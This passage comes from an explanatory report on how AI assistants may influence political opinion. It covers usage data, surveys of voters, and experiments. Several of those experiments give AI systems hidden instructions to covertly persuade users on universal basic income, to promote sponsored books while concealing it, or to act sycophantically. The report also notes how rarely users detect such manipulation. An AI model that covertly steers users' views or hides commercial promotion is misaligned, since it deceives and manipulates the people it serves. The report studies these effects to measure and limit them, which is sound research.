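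As with the trolley problems, some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. The follow-ups a month later make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. But they cover only chatbots told to persuade, so there is no comparable evidence that the effect of an ordinary slanted answer lasts even a week. The experiments also left out the competing influences of a campaign, where an opponent's ad or an argument with a friend may push a voter the other way the next day.

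None of these experiments compared people who talked freely with an unmodified assistant about a question of their own to people who talked with a less slanted version of the same assistant. That comparison would be the most directly relevant to everyday use. Shu's participants read a fixed text, and Fisher's slanted chatbots had hidden instructions.

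## Surveys and usage records: how often people meet political answers

In a survey experiment, researchers show everyone the slanted text. Outside an experiment, voters see such text only if they ask an assistant about politics or come across an AI summary while searching the web. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for election information, while about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations.

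### Ways to measure exposure

Surveys cover every assistant at once and can show which voters use them, but they rely on people noticing and remembering what they did. In a Pew Research Center survey, 10% of American adults were not sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of a search page (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew recruits its panel at random by mail, but only about 3% of the people it originally approached end up answering a given survey. Weighting can correct for this only on traits Pew knows about, such as age and education.

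A company's own records don't depend on users' memory, but they cover only one product, and somebody has to decide which conversations count as political. Anthropic has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each. Small labelling errors can greatly distort estimates of how common rare requests are. If Claude wrongly labelled one in every 10,000 conversations as a request for voting advice, the measured rate would be 0.01% even if nobody had asked for any.

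Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 80 people donated their ChatGPT memories. Donated histories show exactly what a person asked and what the assistant replied, and researchers can use a questionnaire to record the person's politics. But the samples are small, and people with sensitive conversations may refuse to take part or delete some of those conversations first.

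Browser records capture exposure that people may not notice or remember. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* found that most respondents visited a search page with an AI summary within one month. A visit doesn't prove that anyone read the summary, and a browser can't record chats in a phone app.

### What Americans ask Claude

The most detailed public records come from Anthropic, which analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published on October 14, 2026, reports that 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting.

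On Election Day, November 3, about 10% of conversations were political and more than 5% were about elections, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The election share had risen roughly tenfold, and that increase of about 4.5 percentage points is enough to account for the whole rise in political conversations.

Questions asked on Election Day could influence votes out of proportion to their number. In the persuasion experiments, much of the effect faded within a month, but someone who asks an assistant a question on the way to the polls will vote before the effect has had time to fade.

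The measured share of political conversations depends heavily on how they are defined. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, uses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026 and counts only conversations whose main subject was politics or public records. These made up about 0.5% of the US total, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. This stricter definition probably explains most of the gap between 0.5% and 5.75%, because it may exclude conversations that only touch on politics, such as a request to proofread an essay on immigration.

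Free Systems also tested whether elections lead people to talk to Claude about politics more. Of the eleven states that held congressional primaries in May, eight had enough data to analyze. The political share of conversations in those eight rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Comparing the two changes gives an effect of about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of 210 topics rose more in the states with May primaries. The estimate may be too low because Google searches about primaries in those states had already increased in April.

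### Requests for advice on how to vote

Few people ask Claude outright whom or what to vote for. In Anthropic's one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, such requests made up about 0.01% of US conversations. The figure is rough because it represents at most about 25 conversations. Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation and nearly half produced an explanation.

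Voting advice looks much more common in surveys than in usage records. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 8% of U.S. adults were using chatbots to get information about the election. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) adds that 76% of those users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. By contrast, requests for a voting choice made up about 2% of Claude's election conversations (0.01 / 0.51).

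Several differences could produce this gap. If someone asked ten factual questions and one question about how to choose, each in a new chat, that person would count fully toward Pew's 40%, but only one of their eleven conversations in Anthropic's records would be about how to choose. Asking for help with choosing is also a broader category than asking to be told the answer. Pew's figure comes from 427 people, and its margin of error of 5.7 points is far too small to explain the gap.

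Real requests can also be hard to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to fill it in. Claude declined. She then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her with strategic voting, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Labeling only the first exchange would count this conversation as a refusal and miss the later recommendation. The article cannot show how common such conversations are, because its reporters sought out people who had used AI to vote.

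Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests, and in the persuasion experiments, a chatbot moved opinions much further on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on Donald Trump. Requests for advice may therefore be concentrated where a slanted answer would have the most influence.

Counting requests can overstate exposure, because an assistant may not give a useful answer. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, cites a check by the nonprofit States United in which ChatGPT did not list the candidates in 88.9% of its answers about candidates for governor.

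### How a small share of conversations reaches many people

The share of people an assistant reaches with election answers depends on how often they use it and how the election conversations are spread among them:

$$\text{share of users reached}=\frac{n\times p}{c}$$

Here $n$ is the average number of conversations per user, $p$ is the share of conversations about elections, and $c$ is the average number of election conversations among users who have at least one.

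Suppose the average user has 60 conversations during a campaign, and 0.51% of all conversations are about the election. Then 100 users would have 6,000 conversations, including about 31 on the election. If each person who asks about the election does so twice, about 15 of the 100 users have asked, but if each does so ten times, only about three have.

The 60 and the 2 are invented, but they give the same result as Pew's survey, in which 15% of chatbot users were using them for election information. The match shows that a half-percent share of election conversations is no reason to doubt the survey. It doesn't confirm either number, since Claude's users may differ from other people and the share changes during a campaign.

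About three or four of the same 60 conversations would touch on politics in the broad sense (60 × 5.75% = 3.45). Many of these would be about uncontested matters, such as how to use a government service.

Pew's 8% amounts to more than 20 million American adults. If 40% of them sought suggestions about how to choose, that would be about 3% of adults, or over eight million people. Free Systems makes a similar point about Facebook, whose executives often said that politics was only about 6% of what users saw. Many people thought that even this share could affect elections because the platform was so large.

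### Why surveys range from 8% to 40%

The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election-related information, depending on how the question is asked. The lower figure comes from Pew and the higher one from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, two American nonprofits.

Three surveys with published details show how much the question can vary. One is *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a poll by Caucus AI and the polling firm Change Research.

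| Survey, 2026 | People asked | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 12–18 | 5,273 adults from a random panel | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Pew, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults from a random panel | Ever use chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Caucus AI, May 5–10 | 1,892 registered voters, recruited through online ads and text messages | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |

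Pew's October question covered only what people were doing at the time, with one kind of product and for one election. Election Day was still more than two weeks away, so some people who planned to vote then may have asked a chatbot later.

In its poll, Caucus AI asked registered voters what they were likely to do in the future, and people often don't follow through. Registered voters may also be more interested in candidates than other adults are, and a sample recruited through online ads and texts may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. Each of these differences could raise the estimate. Caucus AI also studies what chatbots say about candidates, so it has an interest in showing that voters use them.

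The 40% estimate is too high to describe the same behaviour. Only 49% of adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots at all, so about four in five chatbot users would have had to use one for election information to reach 40%. Pew's October survey found that 15% did. The higher estimate most likely counts more kinds of AI, including search summaries, or covers a longer period. Someone who read one AI summary about a polling place could truthfully report using AI for election information but not using a chatbot for it. The NCoC sample may also include more AI users than Pew's does.

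The 8% figure is closer to the share of people who deliberately ask an assistant about an election, and so could receive the sort of answer that most audits test. An estimate that includes summaries is better for judging how many people get AI-written election information in any form.

Age also makes a large difference. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots for any purpose (49% and 50%). In the Caucus AI poll, only 9% of voters undecided between the parties in the congressional elections expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those supporting Democrats and 17% of those supporting Republicans. The voters who might be easiest to persuade were therefore among the least likely to expect to use one, though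 they were also less likely to use every other source.

### AI summaries in search results

AI summaries in search results reach far more people than chatbots do, because they appear without the user asking for them. In a Pew survey published in October 2025, 65% of Americans said they saw these summaries at least sometimes. By December 2026 the share was 77%, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). Pew also asked whether people ever read the summaries, and in February 2026, 60% of adults said they did.

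None of these figures measure how many people see summaries about politics. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% of registered voters said they were likely to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times the share who expected to use a chatbot. But it is unclear how many political searches produce a summary. Researchers could check browser records to see which searches for candidates' names or ballot measures returned one.

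### Which assistants people use

ChatGPT is by far the most widely used assistant in the United States. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked adults which chatbots they ever used.

| Assistant | Share of US adults who ever use it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |

ChatGPT's share was up from 34% a year earlier and is equivalent to about nine in ten of the adults who use any chatbot (44 / 49). A slant in its answers could therefore reach nearly all chatbot users. But the shares count users rather than conversations, so someone who tried Gemini once counts the same as someone who uses it every hour. The shares also overlap, because many people use more than one assistant.

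Weekly use is a stricter measure. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults in three waves in March and April 2026. In the first wave, 3.0% had used Claude in the past week, and in the last, 4.3% had. So the best public records of political conversations come from an assistant that only a small minority of Americans use. Its users are also unusual in some ways. For example, men are more likely than women to use Claude, while equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT. People who choose Claude mainly for work may ask it about politics less often than ChatGPT's users ask ChatGPT.

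Figures from outside the United States are scarcer and mostly concern news rather than elections. According to the *Digital News Report 2026*, an international survey cited by Lee, 14% of South Koreans get news from AI chatbots each week, twice as many as a year earlier. The average across the countries surveyed was 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 13% of Americans who ever get news from a chatbot, because that share includes people who do so less than weekly. The American share has also risen since 2025, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Of the Americans who get news this way, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, so they don't necessarily believe everything they read.

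### What only the companies can see

An AI company can see what its users ask, what its assistant replies, and how many conversations each account has, while outsiders mostly see only the totals the company publishes. The data Free Systems used gives shares for nearly 1,200 topics by month and state. To protect users' privacy, it leaves out combinations with too few conversations. These omissions hide small states and rare topics, where a local ballot measure might appear.

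Anthropic has started to give outsiders more access to its usage data. In a 2026 pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, and Claude answered the questions. Anthropic believes this is the first time outside researchers have run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data. This improves on published totals because the researchers decide what to measure. But Anthropic picked groups it already had relationships with, and the researchers depended on Claude's reading of the conversations.

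To measure exposure to slanted answers, researchers would need the number of people who asked about a contested question, how often each of them asked, and a slant score for the answers they received. The share of conversations alone is not enough, because it could be the same whether 50,000 people asked once or 5,000 people asked ten times. Several companies would also need to use the same definitions, especially OpenAI, whose assistant has the largest audience. Researchers could then estimate, for example, how many Massachusetts voters asked about rent caps in the month before an election and which way the answers leaned.

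## A field experiment on eight weeks of use

Survey experiments measure how much a persuasive conversation changes people's views, and usage records suggest how rarely such conversations start. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both together. They gave people an assistant for everyday use and secretly had it argue against some users' views on one policy. After eight weeks, those users' opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted other users' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

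### An assistant built for the study

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, a voice mode and a phone app. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed about five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Those who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences to personalize the new one.

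Participants then had four weeks to get used to the assistant. They earned money for weekly tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over this period. Afterward, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to persuade them, while 1,106 had an unmodified one. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation with a different chatbot during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

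The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. It is also a policy that AI companies might want to promote, since a nonprofit chaired by Sam Altman has studied it as a response to job losses from AI.

The assistant argued against each person's existing position, so it opposed UBI with 903 people and supported it with 519. The hidden instruction told it to mention UBI briefly when a conversation offered a natural opening, and otherwise to leave it out. A second model checked these mentions and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

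### Few natural openings

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups got these features, so the comparison stayed fair.

By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had been in at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. Without the new features, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks. The group held 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person, and the assistant raised UBI in roughly 3.4% of them, or about two per person.

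Most other political issues would have given an assistant even fewer natural opportunities to argue a position. On this platform, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5% were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

The final survey asked three questions about UBI before and after a short chat with a chatbot. The chatbot argued against the person's view of UBI in the open-persuasion group and talked about autumn with everyone else.

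| | Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about UBI | 54 words | 212 words |

The yes-or-no item comes from a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month. The researchers counted support as a yes vote and neutral or opposed answers as no votes.

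The effect of hidden persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, and the effect counts as significant because the researchers had preregistered a test for movement in only one direction. The 1-point shift in votes is even less certain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The effect of hidden persuasion is still clearly far smaller than that of the open conversation, whose interval starts at 0.305 SD.

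The tenfold difference also depends on when the researchers asked. People in the open-persuasion group answered immediately after their conversation, while people in the other group may have last heard an argument about UBI weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as it did in the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where 36–42% remained after a month, it would fall to about 0.13–0.15 SD, around four times the effect of hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure the fading directly, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

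### The effect among people reached

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect on people who actually heard the assistant's argument, the researchers divided this effect by the difference in exposure between the groups. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. That increase is lower than the 60% above partly because some conversations mentioned UBI without arguing that side.

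$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.067$$

The paper gives 0.068 SD, presumably because it divides the unrounded figures. The interval runs from 0 to 0.136.

The division assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If passing mentions without a clear argument also changed opinions, 0.068 would be too high. The calculation also assumes that the instruction never kept anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. This assumption is fairly safe, because fewer than 1% of people with the unmodified assistant heard such an argument.

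Rare openings explain only part of the small effect, because people who heard the argument moved about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. About half of the group heard no argument, which halved the average effect and made the gap tenfold.

### Brief mentions and fading

The assistant probably had a weak effect on the people it reached partly because it said so little about UBI. It slipped a few sentences about UBI into an answer about something else, while the open chatbot discussed only UBI and typically wrote about four times as much about it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found signs that AI's advantage over human persuaders comes from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, expert persuaders who had lost to an AI could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. An assistant that mentions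 UBI only in passing loses most of this advantage.

More persuasive conversations did not produce a measurably larger change in opinion. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would offer, then compared opinion change in the top and bottom thirds. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the bottom third averaged 0.78.

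This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment could not reliably detect the difference expected between the two thirds. An average of 1.2 persuasive conversations per person produced a shift of 0.034 SD, or about 0.03 SD per conversation. The two thirds differed by about one conversation, so their expected difference is about 0.03 SD.

The effect's fading over time probably explains another part of the gap. The table shows the effect by how recently a person had written something that gave the assistant a chance to influence them.

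| Last opening before the final survey | Effect of assignment | Estimated effect on people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Within seven days | 0.059 SD | 0.087 SD |
| All respondents | 0.034 SD | 0.068 SD |

Even the most recent group moved only about two fifths as far as people in the open conversation. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. They warn against reading it causally, because people who had an opening that day may differ from others, for example by using the assistant more.

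A pilot that ran during the first four weeks provides better evidence of fading. The researchers randomly assigned participants an assistant instructed either to emphasize the benefits of social media or to give a balanced account, then paid them to discuss social media with it. During the pilot, the one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced version. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD at the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, about 0.06 SD would be left after nine weeks.

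The pilot also shows that a hidden instruction can work reasonably well when the user has raised the subject. The pilot is closer than the main experiment to the slanted answers that audits look for, because people asked about social media and got one side of the case. However, the researchers told them what to ask about, and the one-sided assistant was instructed to leave out harms, while an ordinary assistant's lean is usually milder.

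### What users noticed

People in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than those with the unmodified assistant to agree that their assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). A company that built hidden persuasion into its assistant could therefore lose users.

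All four differences were barely statistically significant, and the researchers added these questions to their plan late in the experiment. The two groups reported similar trust in the assistant and sent similar numbers of messages. But the message counts are weak evidence of whether people would have left, because everyone was paid to hold ten conversations a week.

Other experiments suggest that most people miss hidden persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), frequent e-book readers chose a book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those titles, 61.2% of people picked one, and 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When it also had instructions to hide the promotion, the share who picked one fell to 40.7%, still about twice what chance would produce,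 and 14.6% reported noticing bias. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 80% of participants who were asked to flag manipulative replies flagged none.

The results from the eight-week experiment are compatible with this. Average agreement that the assistant was trying to persuade rose by 0.13 points on the five-point scale. A small minority of suspicious users would be enough to produce that rise. For example, one person in 15 could have moved up by two points while nobody else changed their answer. The survey cannot show how many people correctly identified UBI as the subject.

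Users may not need to recognize manipulation to be protected from it either. In *AI Watchdog*, a well-timed, dismissible warning cut the share of users who followed the AI's steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, without measurably increasing how often they flagged manipulation.

The commercial penalty also probably depends on the direction of an assistant's slant. Velez's assistant argued against each user's existing view, the kind of slant people are most likely to resent. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The conversations were about personal problems, but an assistant that slants political answers toward each user's own side might likewise gain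 users.

### Whether influence builds up with use

Measuring an assistant's influence after a single conversation could understate it if people come to trust the assistant over weeks, or if small effects accumulate. The UBI experiment's weekly surveys, which included one of the three UBI questions, showed no detectable effect in any of seven weeks and no clear upward trend. But people heard so few arguments that any effects had little chance to accumulate.

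Studies of more intensive use have found changes, though mostly in how people see AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk with a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that it acted warmer and more relationship-seeking with some users than with others. After a month, people who had used the warmer versions scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI can be conscious. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

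Repeated use can therefore shift a belief that a single conversation does not. But every conversation with a warm, apparently emotional model bears on whether AI has feelings, whereas very few conversations in the other experiment had anything to do with UBI. Some of Kirk's participants discussed British policy debates, but the main findings concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether personalization increases an assistant's influence on people over time. The Google DeepMind team had 992 people seek advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. As the days went on, people felt closer to the model and found it more competent and useful,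 to about the same degree with and without personalization.

After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice from the two personalized models than from the ordinary one, by 0.35 SD for the model with memory and 0.41 SD for the model with a profile. The model with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalize probably caused its gap. In all three groups, people became more receptive to advice by about 0.08 SD per session.

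That increase suggests that regular users may follow advice more readily than people new to chatbots, which matters for survey experiments. But Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without AI, and they analyzed only people who completed all five days, so they cannot be sure that use itself caused the rise. They also did not measure political opinions.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study that did include a group without AI. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with one of the three kinds of assistant or used none. People with the sycophantic assistant ended up more inclined to ask the AI for advice than those with the neutral one, and nearly as inclined to ask it as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale),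 but did not spend less time with other people. If the same happened with political questions, users might hear fewer objections to a slanted answer, but nobody has tested this.

Repeated conversations can also have benefits that last only while people use the assistant. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) covers four weeks of conversations about true and false claims. People judged claims more accurately with the AI's help, but did not become better at judging new ones on their own.

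### How far the result carries

Persuasion was easier in the UBI experiment than it would normally be, partly because the policy was little known. The researchers expect smaller effects on an issue that already divides the parties. Payments and the added features also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. However, fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in those states generally.

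Other features of the experiment may have made persuasion harder. Participants knew they were in a study and had read on the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on guard. They had also used the assistant for only four weeks, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. The researchers deliberately kept the hidden instruction restrained and changed nothing else. A company could also train its model to be more persuasive or steer its web searches toward partisan sources.

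The main difference from the slants found in audits is that this assistant ran a hidden campaign on one issue and had to work UBI into conversations about other things. A general lean can appear whenever a user asks about a contested question, and it can shape the whole answer instead of a sentence or two. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics in a broad sense, while Velez's assistant brought up UBI in 3.4% of conversations. A general lean would also push all users the same way, whereas this assistant pushed supporters and opponents of UBI in opposite directions.

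A generally slanted assistant could therefore have an effect larger than 0.034 SD. The effect could also be smaller, since a lean across many issues may be too mild on each one to influence anybody.

The nearest comparison comes from social media. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' political opinions more conservative. Weeks of ordinary use can evidently shift opinions when a product affects much of the political material people see. But people mostly see an assistant's political content after asking it a question, while a feed shows them political posts they never asked for. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms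 also found no political effects.

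## Estimating the effect across a whole population

Velez's experiment measured the effect on people who had agreed to use one particular assistant. An estimate for a whole country must also include everyone who never uses an assistant or never asks it about politics. The simplest way to make one is to multiply four numbers:

$$I = u \times e \times d \times r$$

Here $I$ is the average shift in opinion across all adults, $u$ is the share of adults who use an assistant, and $e$ is the share of those users who get a slanted answer on the question. $d$ is the effect on each person who gets a slanted answer, and $r$ is the share of that effect that lasts until it matters, for example until a vote.

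Suppose that every assistant Americans use favours the same side of a ballot measure. The table gives a low and a high case.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use a chatbot ($u$) | 49% (measured) | 49% (measured) |
| Users who get a slanted answer on the measure ($e$) | 3% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) |
| Effect on each of them ($d$) | 0.14 SD (measured) | 0.36 SD (measured) |
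| Share that lasts ($r$) | 18% (measured) | 40% (measured) |
| Average shift ($I$) | 0.0004 SD | 0.021 SD |

The exposure figures start from Pew's finding that 15% of chatbot users were using chatbots for election information in October 2026. The low case assumes that one in five of these people asked about this measure. The high case assumes that they all did, and that an equal number of others asked after the survey.

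The low case takes its effect from GPT-4o's default history summary and the fading of that effect from the social media pilot's nine-week follow-up. The high case takes its effect from the open conversation about basic income and the fading from the one-month follow-up in Britain, so it describes assistants that openly campaign rather than ones with a mild lean. Both cases also assume that these results apply to ordinary answers about a ballot measure.

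If opinions follow a bell curve and the line between yes and no falls near its middle, a shift of 0.01 SD moves about 0.4% of people across the line. The high case would then move about 0.8% of votes, or 25,000 of three million, and the low case about one vote in 7,000. This conversion may underestimate the effect. It implies that the open conversation about basic income would move 14% of people across the line, but the conversation moved 21%. If the same ratio held, the high case would move about 1.2% of votes.

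The two cases differ by a factor of almost 60, and exposure alone accounts for a factor of ten. Better data on how many people ask about a contested question would therefore narrow the estimate more than another experiment on how persuasive chatbots are.

The eight-week experiment provides a rough check because its result of 0.034 SD already accounts for users' exposure, the effect of that exposure, and how much the effect fades. Multiplying this by the 49% of adults who use chatbots gives 0.017 SD, close to the high case. That is probably too high, because ordinary use gives chatbots fewer opportunities to persuade people than the experiment did.

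Multiplying averages can also mislead. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. But a slanted answer may have more effect on the little-known contests that people often ask about. If everyone in the high case asked on Election Day, before the effect had faded, the shift would be 0.053 SD, or about 2 points. Accounting for frequency of use could lower the estimates, since ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) puts daily users at only about 25% of American adults.

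### What one dominant assistant changes

When assistants lean in different directions, some of their influence cancels out. The net slant is the sum of each assistant's share of users multiplied by its slant. Suppose three assistants have 60%, 20% and 20% of users and slants of +1, −1 and 0:

$$0.6(+1)+0.2(-1)+0.2(0)=+0.4$$

If every user chose the first assistant, the net slant would be +1. The population's average shift would be two and a half times as large as in the three-assistant market, even though the assistant's answers had not changed. In the high case, the shift would be 0.021 SD instead of about 0.008 SD.

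Nobody knows in advance which way companies will lean. If each assistant's slant were +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, the typical size of the net slant would be the square root of the sum of the squared market shares. This is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.2^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.66$ for the market above, 0.45 for five assistants with equal shares, and 1 for a monopoly.

This protection disappears if the slants are not independent. Three assistants that all lean +1 have a net slant of +1, no matter how they divide the market. Most audits have found that popular models lean in the same direction, so more companies training on similar text may offset very little of the slant.

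### When the average hides the effect

An assistant that slants its answers toward each user's own side can change many people's opinions without changing the average. Suppose half of a city's voters support a rent cap, rating it 70 out of 100 on average, and the other half oppose it, rating it 30. If the assistant moves each group 2 points further in its own direction, the citywide average stays at 50 but the gap between the groups widens from 40 points to 44. If supporters made up 60% of voters instead, the average would rise by only 0.4 points (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2), even though each group still moved by 2.

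The formula therefore needs a separate calculation for each side. In the Princeton audit, answers moved 0.10 SD toward the user's party, but this figure doesn't measure any change in users' opinions. Evidence on whether such answers push people further apart is mixed. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, Democrats who used a liberal chatbot became less supportive of conservative-backed topics than those who used a neutral one. Republicans who used a conservative chatbot did not become detectably more supportive of the same topics, perhaps because they already supported them strongly.

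### Cable news and campaign ads

Researchers have measured the effects of older media on actual votes. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan relied on cable companies in neighbouring towns having added the conservative channel in different years, for reasons largely unrelated to local politics. They compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available. As a check, they compared the same towns before the channel existed and found no such difference.

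Only about 35% of households could get Fox News in 2000, so the nationwide effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. This is between the low and high cases for assistants. DellaVigna and Kaplan think the effect probably decided that year's very close presidential election.

They also estimated the share of non-Republican viewers whom the channel persuaded to vote Republican, by dividing the change in votes by the change in viewing. Velez used essentially the same calculation to estimate the effect on people who heard the assistant's argument. The result was 3–8% when viewers included anyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11–28% when they included only people who watched for a full half hour. As with surveys of AI use, much of the range comes from how exposure is defined.

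Two of their other findings are relevant to AI assistants. Fox News moved the vote less where cable subscribers had more channels to choose from, as one would expect if competitors weaken a source's influence. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox News mostly did not cover, which suggests that an outlet's general slant can affect votes on subjects the outlet never mentions.

Later work points in the same direction. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu use differences in Fox News's channel position, which affect how much people watch. They estimate that watching 2.5 more minutes a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among viewers who watched more because of the channel's position.

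Single ads have a much smaller effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), showed 34,000 Americans either campaign ads or a car insurance ad during the 2016 election. Across 49 campaign ads, the average effect on a candidate's favourability was 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by Velez's assistant moved opinions by 0.05 points, about as much as one of these ads did right after viewing. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested ads in a real election and also found only a small effect on votes.

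These comparisons give a sense of scale, but assistants differ from television in ways that could make their effect larger or smaller. Fox News viewers may watch for hours, while most users ask an assistant few political questions. But an assistant answers when a person wants to know something, and it can respond to that person's objections. Viewers can also learn a channel's reputation and watch the same broadcast as its critics, whereas an assistant's answers are private and vary between users, and its developer can change them overnight.

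### How many people a study needs

Small effects need very large studies. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(1-R^2)}{\delta^2}$$

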